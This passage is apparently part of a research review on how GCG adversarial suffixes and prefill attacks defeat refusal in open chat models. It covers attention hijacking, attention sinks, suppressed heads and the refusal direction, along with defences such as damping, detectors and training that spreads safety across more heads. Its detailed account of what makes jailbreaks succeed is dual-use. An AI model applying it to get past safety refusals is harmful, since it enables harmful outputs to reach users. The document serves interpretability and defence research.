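A simple example shows how both could be true. Suppose each request produces a refusal signal R, a suffix that takes a share s of the attention reduces the signal to (1 − s) · R, and the language model refuses if what remains is at least 1. Three requests have signals of 2, 4 and 10. A suffix that takes 60 per cent of the attention leaves 0.8, 1.6 and 4.0, and succeeds only on the first request. A suffix that takes 80 per cent leaves 0.4, 0.8 and 2.0, and succeeds on the first two. The second suffix is the stronger hijacker and is more universal, but both suffixes fail on the third request, even though the second still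 takes more attention there.

In this model, the share of attention completely determines which of two suffixes is more universal, but the real relationship is much looser. With a correlation of 0.55, a linear fit on dominance at that layer explains only about 30 per cent of the variance in universality (0.55² ≈ 0.30).

Differences between requests can't explain the remaining 70 per cent of the variation, because Ben-Tov and colleagues tried every suffix on the same 741 requests. Some of it may be measurement error. A program classifies hundreds of thousands of replies as harmful or not, and its mistakes could favor some suffixes. Dominance at a single layer may also be a poor summary of hijacking in the whole model. But much of the variation probably comes from other differences between suffixes, and the direction of what they write is an obvious candidate. Two suffixes with the same dominance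 could differ in universality because one writes against the refusal direction and the other writes in an unrelated direction.

Correlations are weaker evidence than interventions, and Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that rewarding hijacking during optimisation made the resulting suffixes more universal.

### Damping the largest contributions

The opposite intervention weakens hijacking in an attack that already works. Ben-Tov and colleagues scaled down only the largest 1 per cent of the contributions that the final template tokens receive from the input while the model ran. The knockout, by contrast, removes all of the suffix's contributions to the template.

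On a test set, damping reduced the attacks' success rate from about 60 per cent to 9.3, 16.3 and 23.7 per cent on the three models, or by factors of about 6.5, 3.7 and 2.5. The paper claims reductions of 2.5 to 10 times, but the largest in its table of results is about 6.5 times. The models' scores on tests of general usefulness fell by at most 2.2 points.

The starting rate of 60 per cent comes from the mix of prompts that Ben-Tov and colleagues chose for the test, so it isn't GCG's general success rate against these models. The rates with and without damping can still be usefully compared, because both come from the same prompts.

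Attack success fell sharply and usefulness only slightly, which suggests that GCG attacks need these large contributions but models rarely need them to answer ordinary questions. The attacks' influence on the template also seems to be concentrated in relatively few contributions, because scaling down only the largest 1 per cent would barely weaken a suffix that worked through thousands of small changes.

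Damping also bears on dilution, because it leaves the request's attention weight in that head unchanged. It scales down the suffix's contribution after the softmax has already divided attention among the tokens, whereas a knockout before the softmax returns the suffix's attention to the other tokens.

In the example with a neutral suffix, the request has a weight of 0.24 and the head writes 1.2 units along the refusal direction. Cutting the suffix's contribution to a tenth leaves that total unchanged, because the suffix contributes nothing along that direction. With the suffix that writes −1 per unit of attention, the same cut raises the total from 0.5 to 1.13, still far below the 4.0 units of an unattacked request. So if suffixes only took attention away from the request, and each head worked separately, damping the suffix's contribution should do little to restore refusal.

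Yet damping the suffix's contribution restored refusal in a large share of attacks, so what the suffix writes to the residual stream probably matters as well as the attention it takes. The suffix may write against the refusal direction. It may also change the queries of later heads, which would attend to the request more normally if the template tokens had taken in less of the suffix. Normalisation could also weaken the refusal signal, because a very large contribution in any direction lengthens the residual stream, and rescaling then shrinks the signal. In that case, damping would strengthen the signal even if the suffix had written nothing against it. The success rates alone don't show which of these effects matters most, but measuring the projection onto the refusal direction with and without damping would narrow it down.

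### Attention sinks

A string of odd characters has to compete for attention with a request that the model has good reason to attend to. Research on attention sinks offers an explanation of how it can win. An attention sink is a token that receives a very large share of attention even though its meaning doesn't warrant it, and the commonest example is the first token of the text. Gu, Pang and colleagues found sinks in autoregressive language models of all kinds, including small ones. (An autoregressive model writes text one token at a time, as chat models do.)

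Softmax offers a natural explanation for attention sinks, because it makes a head's attention weights add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant to that head. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes sinks as places where the model puts this unneeded attention. The group discovered how much models depend on sinks by studying long conversations, where models began to produce gibberish when software dropped the oldest tokens to save memory. Keeping the first four tokens permanently and discarding only later ones allowed the models to process more than four million tokens without breaking down.

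Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, trace attention sinks to massive activations, which are extremely large values in the residual stream. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, sinks appeared when the vector of the beginning-of-sequence token (a special token that marks the start of the text) grew extremely long in the middle layers. Removing these activations had the effects their theory predicted, which supports a causal link.

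The first token is present with or without an attack, so it is not a problem for refusal. But other tokens can become sinks too. *Attention Sinks*, which studies sinks beyond the first token, gives punctuation as the common example and calls such sinks prompt-dependent because they appear only in some texts. Wong, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, note that earlier researchers found sinks of this kind to behave much like the first token, emerging at the same layer, lasting through the rest of the network and attracting a great deal of attention. Wong and colleagues also identified a separate class, secondary sinks, which don't follow this pattern.

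A suffix gives an attacker 20 or so tokens in which to place a sink, and one token could be enough. In the earlier example, each of the suffix's 20 tokens needed a score about 3 higher to raise the suffix's share of attention from a tenth to seven tenths. A single token with a score about 6 higher would have the same effect, even if the other 19 kept their original scores.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes are prone to becoming attention sinks. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276 per cent, and attenuating it reduced attack success by up to 84 per cent. These are relative changes, so a rise of 276 per cent would take a success rate of 20 per cent to about 75 per cent, and a fall of 84 per cent would take a rate of 50 per cent to 8 per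 cent. They are also the largest changes observed, so the typical effect is smaller. The results held across several models and methods of generating suffixes.

Both strengthening and weakening the sinks gives more convincing evidence than only weakening them, because many kinds of interference could break an attack but few would make it work better. If attacks succeed more often with stronger sinks and less often with weaker ones, the sinks are unlikely to be a side effect.

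### From sinks to the refusal direction

According to the sink paper, sink tokens also change the residual stream along the refusal direction, and these changes add up across layers until the stream is much less aligned with refusal. Each change can be small. Suppose that ten layers each add 0.4 units along the refusal direction, for a total of 4.0. If a sink subtracts 0.3 in each layer, the total falls to 1.0, even though each layer still adds a net 0.1 toward refusal.

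A head that attends to a sink because it has nothing to copy should copy almost nothing from it, so such a sink would weaken refusal only by dilution. But according to *Attention Sinks*, a sink also adds a common direction to the tokens that attend to it. If a sink in a suffix did this to the template tokens, and the common direction pointed partly away from refusal, it would produce the small subtractions in the example. This is a conjecture, since that paper is about sinks in general and not about attacks.

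The high dominance of GCG suffixes also fits better with attention sinks that contribute to the output than with sinks whose value vectors are close to zero. A near-zero sink would add almost nothing to its suffix's score, however much attention it received. It could raise the suffix's share only indirectly, by reducing what other tokens contribute, and the rest of the suffix would then have to supply the output.

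Dominance doesn't measure direction, so the results of Ben-Tov and colleagues don't show that the suffix suppresses the refusal signal. The sink paper measures alignment with refusal and finds that it falls. To connect the two studies, researchers could apply the same split by source token to many suffixes of varying quality and project each suffix's contribution onto the refusal direction. If the amount a suffix writes against refusal predicted its universality better than dominance does (a correlation of 0.55), direction would explain some of the variation that dominance doesn't. If not, the size of the disturbance might matter more than its direction.

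The knockout also covers all the heads at once, so refusal would return whether the suffix had captured eight heads or every head in the model.

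## Are only a few attention heads affected?

Neither Ben-Tov and colleagues' knockout nor Arditi and colleagues' study of eight heads shows how many heads an attack changes. Yin, Han and Li searched more widely in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. They measured every head up to the layer where they found the refusal direction and sorted the heads by how attacks changed their output. This covered 416 heads in Llama-3 8B (layers 0 to 12) and 480 in Llama-2 7B (layers 0 to 14).

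### Tracing the refusal direction back through a head

The matrix W that determines what a head copies is a product of two smaller matrices. The value matrix W_V compresses the vector x(j), which has 4,096 entries in these models, into a value vector with 128. The output matrix W_O expands the value vector back to full length so that the head can add it to the residual stream. Per unit of attention, token j therefore writes this amount along the refusal direction:

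r̂ · W_O W_V x(j) = (W_Oᵀ r̂) · W_V x(j) = (W_Vᵀ W_Oᵀ r̂) · x(j)

The superscript T marks a transpose, a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. A matrix can move from one side of a dot product to the other if it is transposed, and each step in the formula moves one matrix. The vector W_Oᵀ r̂ is the refusal direction mapped into the head's own 128-entry space, and the last form maps it into the space of the head's input.

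For example, suppose W_O turns a value vector (a, b) into the stream vector (2a, b, a), and the refusal direction is (1, 0, 0). Then W_Oᵀ r̂ is (2, 0), so a token with the value vector (3, 7) adds 2 · 3 + 0 · 7 = 6 units along the refusal direction.

This works because both matrices are linear. Yin and colleagues left out MLP blocks, which aren't linear, and normalisation. Their counts therefore cover only attention heads and reflect each head's direct contribution along the refusal direction.

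### Sorting the heads

Yin and colleagues began with about 10,000 attack attempts using GCG and other methods. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the attacked version. This left 378 pairs for Llama-2 7B and 176 for Llama-3 8B, or 3.8 and 1.8 per cent of the attempts. Because the sample mixes attack methods, the results describe jailbreaks in general and apply to GCG suffixes only as far as these behave like the other attacks.

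For each head, they projected the output at the end of the prompt onto the refusal direction and compared the distributions for benign, harmful and attacked prompts. The overlap of two distributions p and q is

overlap = ∫ min(p(x), q(x)) dx

The overlap between two distributions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. An attack counts as changing a head if the distributions for harmful and attacked prompts overlap by less than 0.5. The paper calls heads whose output falls "adversarially compromised" (suppressed) and heads whose output rises "safety-aligned" (strengthened).

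The attack suppressed 21 heads and strengthened 17 in Llama-3 8B, together 9 per cent of the heads examined. In Llama-2 7B it suppressed 20 and strengthened 19, or 8 per cent. Another 80 heads in Llama-3 and 43 in Llama-2 responded differently to harmful and benign prompts but changed little under attack. More than 60 per cent of the suppressed heads were in layers 0 to 3, while most of the strengthened ones were in layers 5 to 12.

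These numbers depend heavily on the threshold, as the paper's sensitivity analysis makes clear:

| Overlap threshold | Llama-3 8B, suppressed | Llama-3 8B, strengthened | Llama-2 7B, suppressed | Llama-2 7B, strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 45 | 51 | 40 | 44 |
| 0.7 | 98 | 98 | 79 | 86 |
| 0.9 | 207 | 207 | 218 | 237 |

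Yin and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold for thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6. But the number of heads that count as changed rises smoothly with the threshold, and no gap separates them from the rest. At 0.7, nearly half the heads in Llama-3 count as changed. An attack seems to change a few heads a lot and many others somewhat.

Every attack in the sample succeeded, so the sorting can't show whether failed attacks suppress the same heads. Adding the same attack text to a harmless request would also show which heads react to the text itself and which react to its combination with a harmful request.

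### Could an undirected disturbance produce the same two groups?

The split into suppressed and strengthened heads is weak evidence that attacks single out particular heads. If attack text changed every head's output at random, with no connection to refusal, about half the heads would write more along the refusal direction than before and half would write less. Sorting them by the sign of the change would give two groups of roughly equal size at any threshold, as in the table. Llama-3 70B, for which only 40 pairs qualified, had 62 suppressed and 83 strengthened heads, and 145 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. This assessment is an inference from the published counts, not a finding of Yin and colleagues.

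The concentration of suppressed heads in the early layers is harder to explain by random disturbances. Layers 0 to 3 contain 31 per cent of the heads examined in Llama-3 and 27 per cent in Llama-2, but well over half of the suppressed heads. Random disturbances would spread the suppressed heads across the layers in the same proportions as the heads examined.

A disturbance might still push many heads in one layer the same way without being aimed at refusal, because all the heads in a layer take the same vectors as input. In layer 0 these vectors are the token embeddings, which don't depend on context. A head there can respond to individual tokens, such as "malware", but not to the meaning of a request, so its output can't reflect whether the request as a whole is harmful. Both heads that Yin and colleagues use to illustrate suppression are in layer 0. If an attack suppresses such a head,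 the effect comes from which tokens the attack contains and how much attention each one draws.

### Suppressing the heads on purpose

To test whether the suppressed heads matter, Yin and colleagues imitated the suppression on plain harmful requests, which the models almost always refused. They subtracted a multiple of each selected head's refusal vector from that head's output. The table shows the percentage of requests the models then complied with.

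| Heads that received the push | Llama-3 8B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight suppressed heads | 95.0 | 81.6 |
| All suppressed heads (21 and 20) | 99.5 | 83.7 |
| The same number of random heads | 4.0 | 10.2 |

The random-head results are averages over ten runs, and the Llama-2 average is uncertain by more than 11 points either way. Even so, the difference between the suppressed and random heads is very large. This is evidence that the suppressed heads have a special role in refusal, since ranking heads by random changes would not be expected to pick out such heads.

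The random-head control could be stricter. Most of the random heads are in later layers than the suppressed ones, and a change in an earlier layer passes through more of the model. The same procedure also pushes some heads harder than others along the refusal direction, because the size of the push depends on each head's output matrix. Testing random heads from layers 0 to 3 with pushes of equal size would show how much of the gap is due to these differences.

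The experiment resembles steering, in which researchers add or subtract a direction to change a model's behavior. Arditi and colleagues had already made models comply by erasing the refusal direction throughout the model. The new finding is that pushing against refusal in only eight heads can be enough.

Yin and colleagues do not claim that attacks operate only through these heads. To test whether real attacks depend on suppressing them, researchers could restore the heads to their usual output during a successful attack and check whether the model refuses again. If it still complied, the attack would have another route, and suppressing these heads would be one effect among several.

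Eight heads are not enough in a larger model. In Llama-3 70B, tested on 50 requests, intervening in eight heads produced about 7 per cent compliance, hardly more than the 6 per cent without intervention. Intervening in 20 heads raised compliance to 76 per cent, and in 40 heads to 97 per cent. But those 40 heads are only 2.3 per cent of the 1,728 examined, close to the 1.9 per cent that eight heads represent among the 416 examined in the smaller model.

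### What the attack's tokens write

Yin and colleagues also split each head's output by source token, which is the kind of measurement that could tell dilution from opposition. They standardised the contributions, so that a total of 0 is the head's average on benign prompts and a total of 1 is one standard deviation above it. Token j contributes

z(j) = weight(i, j) · (r̂ · W x(j) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's projection on benign prompts. The attention weights sum to 1, so the contributions of all tokens add up to the head's standardised output.

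The tokens of the harmful request contributed about the same to both kinds of head, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The difference between the heads came from the attack's tokens, whose median contribution was about −1.5 in the suppressed heads and about +1.5 in the strengthened ones. In Llama-3 70B, these medians were about −4 and +2.

The formula subtracts the benign average from every token's output, so a token that writes nothing gets a negative score in any head whose benign average is positive. A contribution of −1.5 therefore doesn't by itself show that the attack's tokens write against refusal. Two invented heads illustrate the problem, both with half their attention on the attack's tokens.

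| Head's benign mean | Benign standard deviation | Attack tokens write, per unit of attention | Standardised contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 · (0 − 3) / 1 = −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 0.5 · (−3 − 0) / 1 = −1.5 |

The upper row is dilution and the lower row is opposition, but their scores are identical. Telling them apart requires each head's average projection on harmless prompts. The whole stream's projection is roughly zero on most of these prompts, but a single head's average can be well above or below zero if other heads offset it.

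The result does rule out the possibility that the suffix only dilutes the prompt as ordinary text would. Tokens that contributed as much as the average benign prompt would score close to zero, however much attention they received. The attack's tokens contribute less than that in the suppressed heads. Splitting the contributions of a random suffix in the same way would show how much of this effect any unusual string can produce.

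In the strengthened heads, the attack's tokens add to the refusal signal. For suffixes, this may be because by layers 5 to 12 their tokens have had several layers to copy some of the signal from the request, and a head that attends to the suffix would pick it up there. In layers 0 to 3, the tokens have had little or no chance to copy it. This would explain part of the separation by layer without assuming that the attack specifically targets early heads.

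The standardised scores can't be added across heads to find the net effect because each head has its own standard deviation. A head that barely varies on benign prompts can move by several standard deviations while contributing very little. In the original units, attacks reduced the average size of the activations in later layers by 44 per cent in Llama-2 (layers 14 to 25) and 28 per cent in Llama-3 (layers 12 to 25). Switching off the strengthened heads reduced the remaining activation size by a further 18 per cent in Llama-2 and 14 per cent in Llama-3. Because these are averages over 384 and 448 heads, a few large heads could account for much of the fall, but the weakening extends beyond the early layers where most of the suppressed heads are.

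### A detector that reads many heads

Activations that persist during an attack can help detect it. Yin and colleagues built a detector that selects components whose activations on benign and harmful prompts overlap by less than 0.3, standardises their outputs and averages the highest scores. If the average exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the prompt before the model replies. The detector needs no training, although they used validation data to choose the threshold.

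The most relevant of their ten test sets is HarmBench-Adversarial, which contains 569 harmful requests modified by GCG and other automated attacks, and 569 benign prompts. They scored the detector by macro-F1, which combines accuracy on harmful and benign prompts, with a maximum of 1. As a baseline, they counted the model's own refusals as flags. On this set, the detector scored higher than the baseline for Qwen 7B (0.901 against 0.565) and Gemma 2B (0.916 against 0.737), but lower for Llama-2 7B (0.797 against 0.832). Averaged over all ten sets, the detector in Llama-3 8B scored 0.888, slightly above the 0.880 of WildGuard, a model trained specifically to recognise harmful prompts.

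One weakness of the detector is that it raises false alarms. In Llama-3 8B, it wrongly flagged 58 per cent of a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The model itself wrongly refused 67 per cent of them.

The number of components that gave the best results ranged from 38 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma to 875 in Llama-3 8B. Information about whether a prompt is harmful is therefore available almost everywhere in Llama-3, although intervening on eight heads is enough to stop the model from refusing. Blocking refusal may require changing only a few heads even if very many carry a signal related to it.

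### Why another study finds the important heads in later layers

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranked heads by the size of their projection onto the refusal direction, much as Arditi and colleagues did. The study used 50 harmful prompts and four models from the Llama and Qwen families. The highest-ranking heads were largely the same across prompts, but they were in the middle and upper layers, not layers 0 to 3.

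One ranking measures how clearly a head's distributions separate, so a head in layer 1 may rank as strongly suppressed even if it writes only a little along the refusal direction. Huang and colleagues instead rank heads by how much they write along that direction. This favors heads that write a large, finished signal and misses early heads that matter mainly through their effect on later components.

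Huang and colleagues then measured the top eight heads in Llama-2 under several attacks, including a variant of GCG. The heads' combined score fell under every attack, consistent with the result for Qwen 1.8B, but different attacks weakened different heads. One attack reduced one head's score almost to zero and raised another's, so there seems to be no fixed set of heads that every attack has to disable. The score ignores the sign of the projection. A head that switched from writing 4 units toward refusal to writing 4 units against it would keep the same score, so the measured falls may understate the change.

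If refusal depends on too few heads, spreading it over more should make attacks harder. Huang and colleagues tested this by training the models further on 256 harmful instructions while randomly switching off each head half the time. Afterwards, removing the top-ranked heads raised the rate of harmful replies much more gradually than before. The GCG variant's success rate fell from 74–81 per cent to zero in three models, and from 75 to 8 per cent in the fourth. Refusals of harmless prompts changed little. Some of the gain may come from the additional safety training, but the results fit the view that concentrating refusal in a few heads makes a model easier to attack.

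### Removing a head and redirecting it

Before this training, removing heads weakened refusal, though it took a fair number of them. In Huang and colleagues' Llama-3 example, the model answered a harmful request after they removed 50 of its 1,024 heads. Removing a component is a common way to test whether it matters, but an adversarial suffix leaves the heads in place and changes what they attend to, which can have a very different effect.

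Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, compared two ways of disabling attention heads in Llama-2 7B. The first effectively removes a head by shrinking its output almost to zero. The second keeps the output but spreads the head's attention evenly over all the tokens available to it, so it no longer focuses on the ones that matter.

When heads were selected for their effect on a whole collection of harmful requests, spreading attention evenly in one to five of them raised the share of requests the model complied with by an average of 68 percentage points on one test set and 63 on another. Shrinking the heads' output instead raised it by 2 and 0 points. The gap was smaller when heads were selected separately for each request. Spreading attention evenly then raised compliance by 46 and 50 points, and shrinking the output raised it by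 22 and 30.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. They suggest that other parts of the model can make up for a missing head, while a head that spreads its attention evenly fails to extract the information that refusal depends on. However, their two methods picked out largely different heads, so part of the difference may come from which heads they disabled rather than how they disabled them. Applying both methods to the same heads would show whether it does.

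Srivastava and Panda (2026) similarly report in *Attention Is Where You Attack* that removing heads that attend to safety instructions barely changed refusal, whereas redirecting attention in the same layers changed it more.

A numerical example shows why the two can differ. Suppose a head writes 4.0 units along the refusal direction, the rest of the model writes 6.0, and the model refuses if the total is at least 5.0. An adversarial suffix then moves 70 per cent of the head's attention to other tokens.

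| Case | Head writes | Rest of the model writes | Total | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head intact | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | Refusal |
| Head removed | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Refusal |
| Redirected to neutral tokens | 1.2 | 6.0 | 7.2 | Refusal |
| Redirected to tokens that write −4 per unit of attention | −1.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 | Compliance |
| Redirected to neutral tokens, which mislead later components | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.2 | Compliance |

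If nothing else changes, diluting a head's refusal signal weakens refusal less than removing the head does, because the diluted head still writes part of that signal. So when redirecting a head weakens refusal more than removing it does, dilution can't be the whole explanation. The head may be writing against refusal, as in the fourth row. Or it may be passing on information from the wrong tokens, which later heads use in their queries and MLP blocks use as input, as in the last row. Removing the head prevents this because it then passes on nothing.

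Adding text to redirect attention can also affect heads that the researchers did not select. The even-attention experiment avoids this problem because it changes only the selected heads.

Removal experiments can therefore underestimate how much an attack weakens refusal by redirecting a head's attention. Llama-2 still refused when Arditi and colleagues switched off its refusal heads, but the same heads might weaken refusal much more if they stayed on and attended to a suffix.

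## Does the model still register that the request is harmful?

A model can refuse a request for being harmful only if its activations carry information about the harm. A suffix that acts specifically on refusal should leave this information intact and remove only its effect on the reply, while a suffix that disturbs the activations more generally should weaken both the information and the refusal signal.

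Because of the causal mask, a suffix cannot change any information about harm at the request's own tokens, so only measurements at the suffix's tokens and the final template tokens can distinguish the two explanations. Yin and colleagues' detector still flags many attacked prompts, which suggests that some information about harm reaches the end of the prompt.

### An early disagreement

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) tested whether Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, still registers that a request is harmful when a suffix is added. They recorded the model's vectors for 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions, computed the differences between pairs, and took the direction along which these differences varied most. Projections onto this direction distinguished harmful from harmless instructions in a new test set with more than 90 per cent accuracy, both without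 a suffix and with a GCG suffix that made Vicuna comply in the vast majority of cases. They concluded that Vicuna complies for some reason other than mistaking harmful requests for harmless ones.

Arditi and colleagues noted the contrast with their own result for Qwen 1.8B, where a suffix lowered the similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests. Both results can be true if the model represents harm and refusal along separate directions, because a suffix could then shrink the refusal component without shrinking the harm component.

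The two methods may still find the same direction, however. Both contrast harmful prompts with harmless ones, which differ in harm and usually also in whether the model refuses them. The main difference is that Arditi and colleagues chose among their candidate directions by their effect on refusal. Token position doesn't explain the disagreement, since *Representation Engineering* also takes its vectors from the last token of the prompt by default.

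The results could agree even if both teams had found the same direction, because one measured a level and the other measured accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a suffix lowers every prompt's projection by 7.

| Request | Projection without suffix | Projection with suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 1 |
| Harmless | 1 | −6 |

The attacked harmful request has the same projection as a plain harmless one, as in Qwen 1.8B. But when harmful and harmless requests have the same suffix, the gap between them is still 7, so a classifier that compares them makes no mistakes. Arditi and colleagues' harmless baseline had no suffix, so their experiment doesn't rule out that the model still separates the two kinds of request. The two teams also used different models and one optimised suffix each, so less interesting explanations are possible.

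### Harm at the end of the message, refusal at the end of the template

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found better evidence for two directions in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They first deleted the final template tokens, so that the reply began immediately after the user's message. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100 to 85 per cent in Llama-2, from 96 to 59 per cent in Llama-3 and from 98 to 81 per cent in Qwen2. Refusal therefore seems to depend partly on the template tokens, even though the last token of the message can already attend to the whole request.

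Harm and refusal are hard to separate in ordinary prompts because they nearly always occur together. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied the exceptions, which were harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company. For each exception they computed

s = cos(x, mean of refused harmful requests) − cos(x, mean of answered harmless requests)

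where cos is the cosine similarity, and x and the two means come from the same layer and token position. A positive score means that x is closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the last token of the message, answered harmful requests mostly had positive scores and refused harmless ones mostly had negative scores, so the vectors grouped by harm. At the last template token, the pattern reversed and the vectors grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference of means at each position to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between these directions was only about 0.1.

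Adding either direction to harmless requests can make a model refuse them. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94 per cent of the time and the refusal direction up to 100 per cent. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Since both can cause refusals, refusals alone don't show whether the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a task in which a harmful request calls for a positive answer. They described a user's request to the model and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm.

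| Direction added to a harmless request | Reply to the request itself | Answer to the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Usually complies | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Refuses more often | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Refuses more often | Mostly stays "No" |

Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests moved the answer towards "No", while subtracting the refusal direction didn't. The harmfulness direction therefore seems to influence how the model judges a request and, through that judgement, whether it refuses.

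The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but it's also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction could produce it even if the model's judgement had changed. Zhao and colleagues also had to add the refusal direction at every token, including the template, because adding it to the request alone had almost no effect, whereas they added the harmfulness direction only before the question.

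### Harmfulness scores under GCG suffixes

Zhao and colleagues averaged s across layers to get a harmfulness score at the end of the message and a refusal score at the end of the template. Successful GCG attacks generally made the refusal score negative, but the harmfulness score often stayed high. The table shows how many of the successful attacks still had a positive harmfulness score, with persuasively reworded requests for comparison.

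| Successful attack | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

The numbers are lower for persuasion, so the score doesn't simply label every jailbreak harmful. Rewording a request can apparently make it look harmless to the model, whereas a suffix leaves the wording unchanged. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, also classified 97.8 to 100 per cent of the GCG prompts as harmful.

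Zhao and colleagues don't report results for harmless requests with a GCG suffix, which would be a useful control. If the suffix itself pushed the vector at the end of the message towards the harmful group, harmless requests with the suffix would score as harmful too, and the 100 per cent would be little evidence that the model registers the harm in the request.

By their definition, the harmfulness score is read at the last token of the user's message. Under attack, that should be the last token of the suffix, though they don't spell this out for attacked prompts. If so, the result shows that information about harm reaches the suffix. A reading at the last token of the original request couldn't have shown this, because the causal mask prevents the suffix from affecting earlier tokens and the score would have stayed the same regardless. The hijacking described earlier happens one step later,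 when the template tokens attend to the message. A high harmfulness score before that step and a low refusal score after it are consistent with a failure of transfer, but they don't show whether the failure affects only refusal or everything the template tokens would normally pick up.

*From Stories to Features* reports shifts at the later position, the last template token, towards concepts such as harmful-content generation. These shifts are hard to reconcile with the idea that an attacked request looks harmless to the model there. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling ciphered requests, which fits an unreadable suffix rather well. However, these concepts may describe the reply the model is about to write rather than its assessment of the request.

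A single harmfulness score can also miss harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between kinds of harm more than refusal directions do. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, scores built from their usual examples detected only 20 to 53 per cent of harmful texts in Qwen2 and Llama-3, depending on the category. Adding a few examples from each category raised this to between 83 and 96 per cent. A low score under attack could therefore mean the model represents the harm along a direction the researchers didn't measure.

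### From harm features to refusal features

If the model represents harm and refusal separately, its representation of harm presumably feeds into its representation of refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Many of these features match recognisable concepts.

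They searched for features that influence refusal in seven categories of harmful request. They treated features that appeared in every category (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) as refusal features, and features specific to some categories as harm features. They then reversed the harm features by multiplying their activations by −3 and measured the refusal features at the final template tokens. The activation of the refusal features fell by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama, compared with only 5 and 19 per cent when they did the same to random sets of features 100 times as large. Reversing the harm features also made the models less likely to open with "I", as in "I cannot". Harm features therefore seem to drive refusal features, although the labels are imprecise because both kinds came from a pool chosen for its similarity to the refusal direction.

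GCG failed on both models, so the next experiment used suffixes from a different collection, AdvSuffixes. These are partly readable and contain framing words such as "fictional" or "satirical", which could change how a model interprets the request in ways that gibberish doesn't. The full suffixes suppressed the refusal features by 72 per cent in Gemma and 35 per cent in Llama. Reversing the harm features on the same requests without a suffix suppressed the refusal features by 50 per cent in Gemma and 49 per cent in Llama.

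Yeo and colleagues also added a suffix one token at a time and reversed the harm features at each step. In an example from Gemma, suppression of the refusal features jumped at the token for "fictional", and after that, reversing the harm features added much less suppression. They take this as a sign that certain suffix tokens affect the refusal features in much the same way as losing the harm features does.

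But the added suppression would shrink even if harm features influenced refusal as strongly as before. Suppose that reversing the harm features always halves the refusal features' activation. Without a suffix, this lowers the activation from 100 to 50, a loss of 50 points. If a suffix has already lowered the activation to 28, halving it removes 14 points. The experiment would show a broken link between harm and refusal only if reversing the harm features also removed a smaller proportion of the activation with a suffix than without one.

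Yeo and colleagues' results for harmful requests reworded to look harmless suggest that both harm and refusal features are partly weakened. In successful attacks, refusal features fell by 73 per cent and harm features by 49 per cent in Gemma, compared with 40 and 10 per cent in Llama. The large changes came mainly from the final template tokens. Rewording changes the request itself, so these figures don't carry over to suffixes, but they show that harm features can weaken at the template tokens along with refusal features.

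### Prefilled replies

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is", and the model continues from there. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied this attack in four small chat models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters). The attack is a useful comparison to suffixes because the added text comes after the whole prompt, including the chat template.

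The attack cut refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 3 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and to between 0 and 5 per cent in the other three models. Kwon also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations at the last token of the prompt to estimate how likely a request is to be harmful. Its average score for harmful requests the models answered under the attack was between 0.91 and 0.98, about as high as for requests they refused without the attack. Harmless requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 0.055.

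Kwon points out that the causal mask guarantees that a prefill doesn't change this reading. The experiment shows that the reading was high to begin with, so a failure to represent the harm doesn't explain why the models complied. The guarantee doesn't extend to suffixes, which come before the last token of the prompt, and Kwon cautions that such attacks can weaken or displace the representation.

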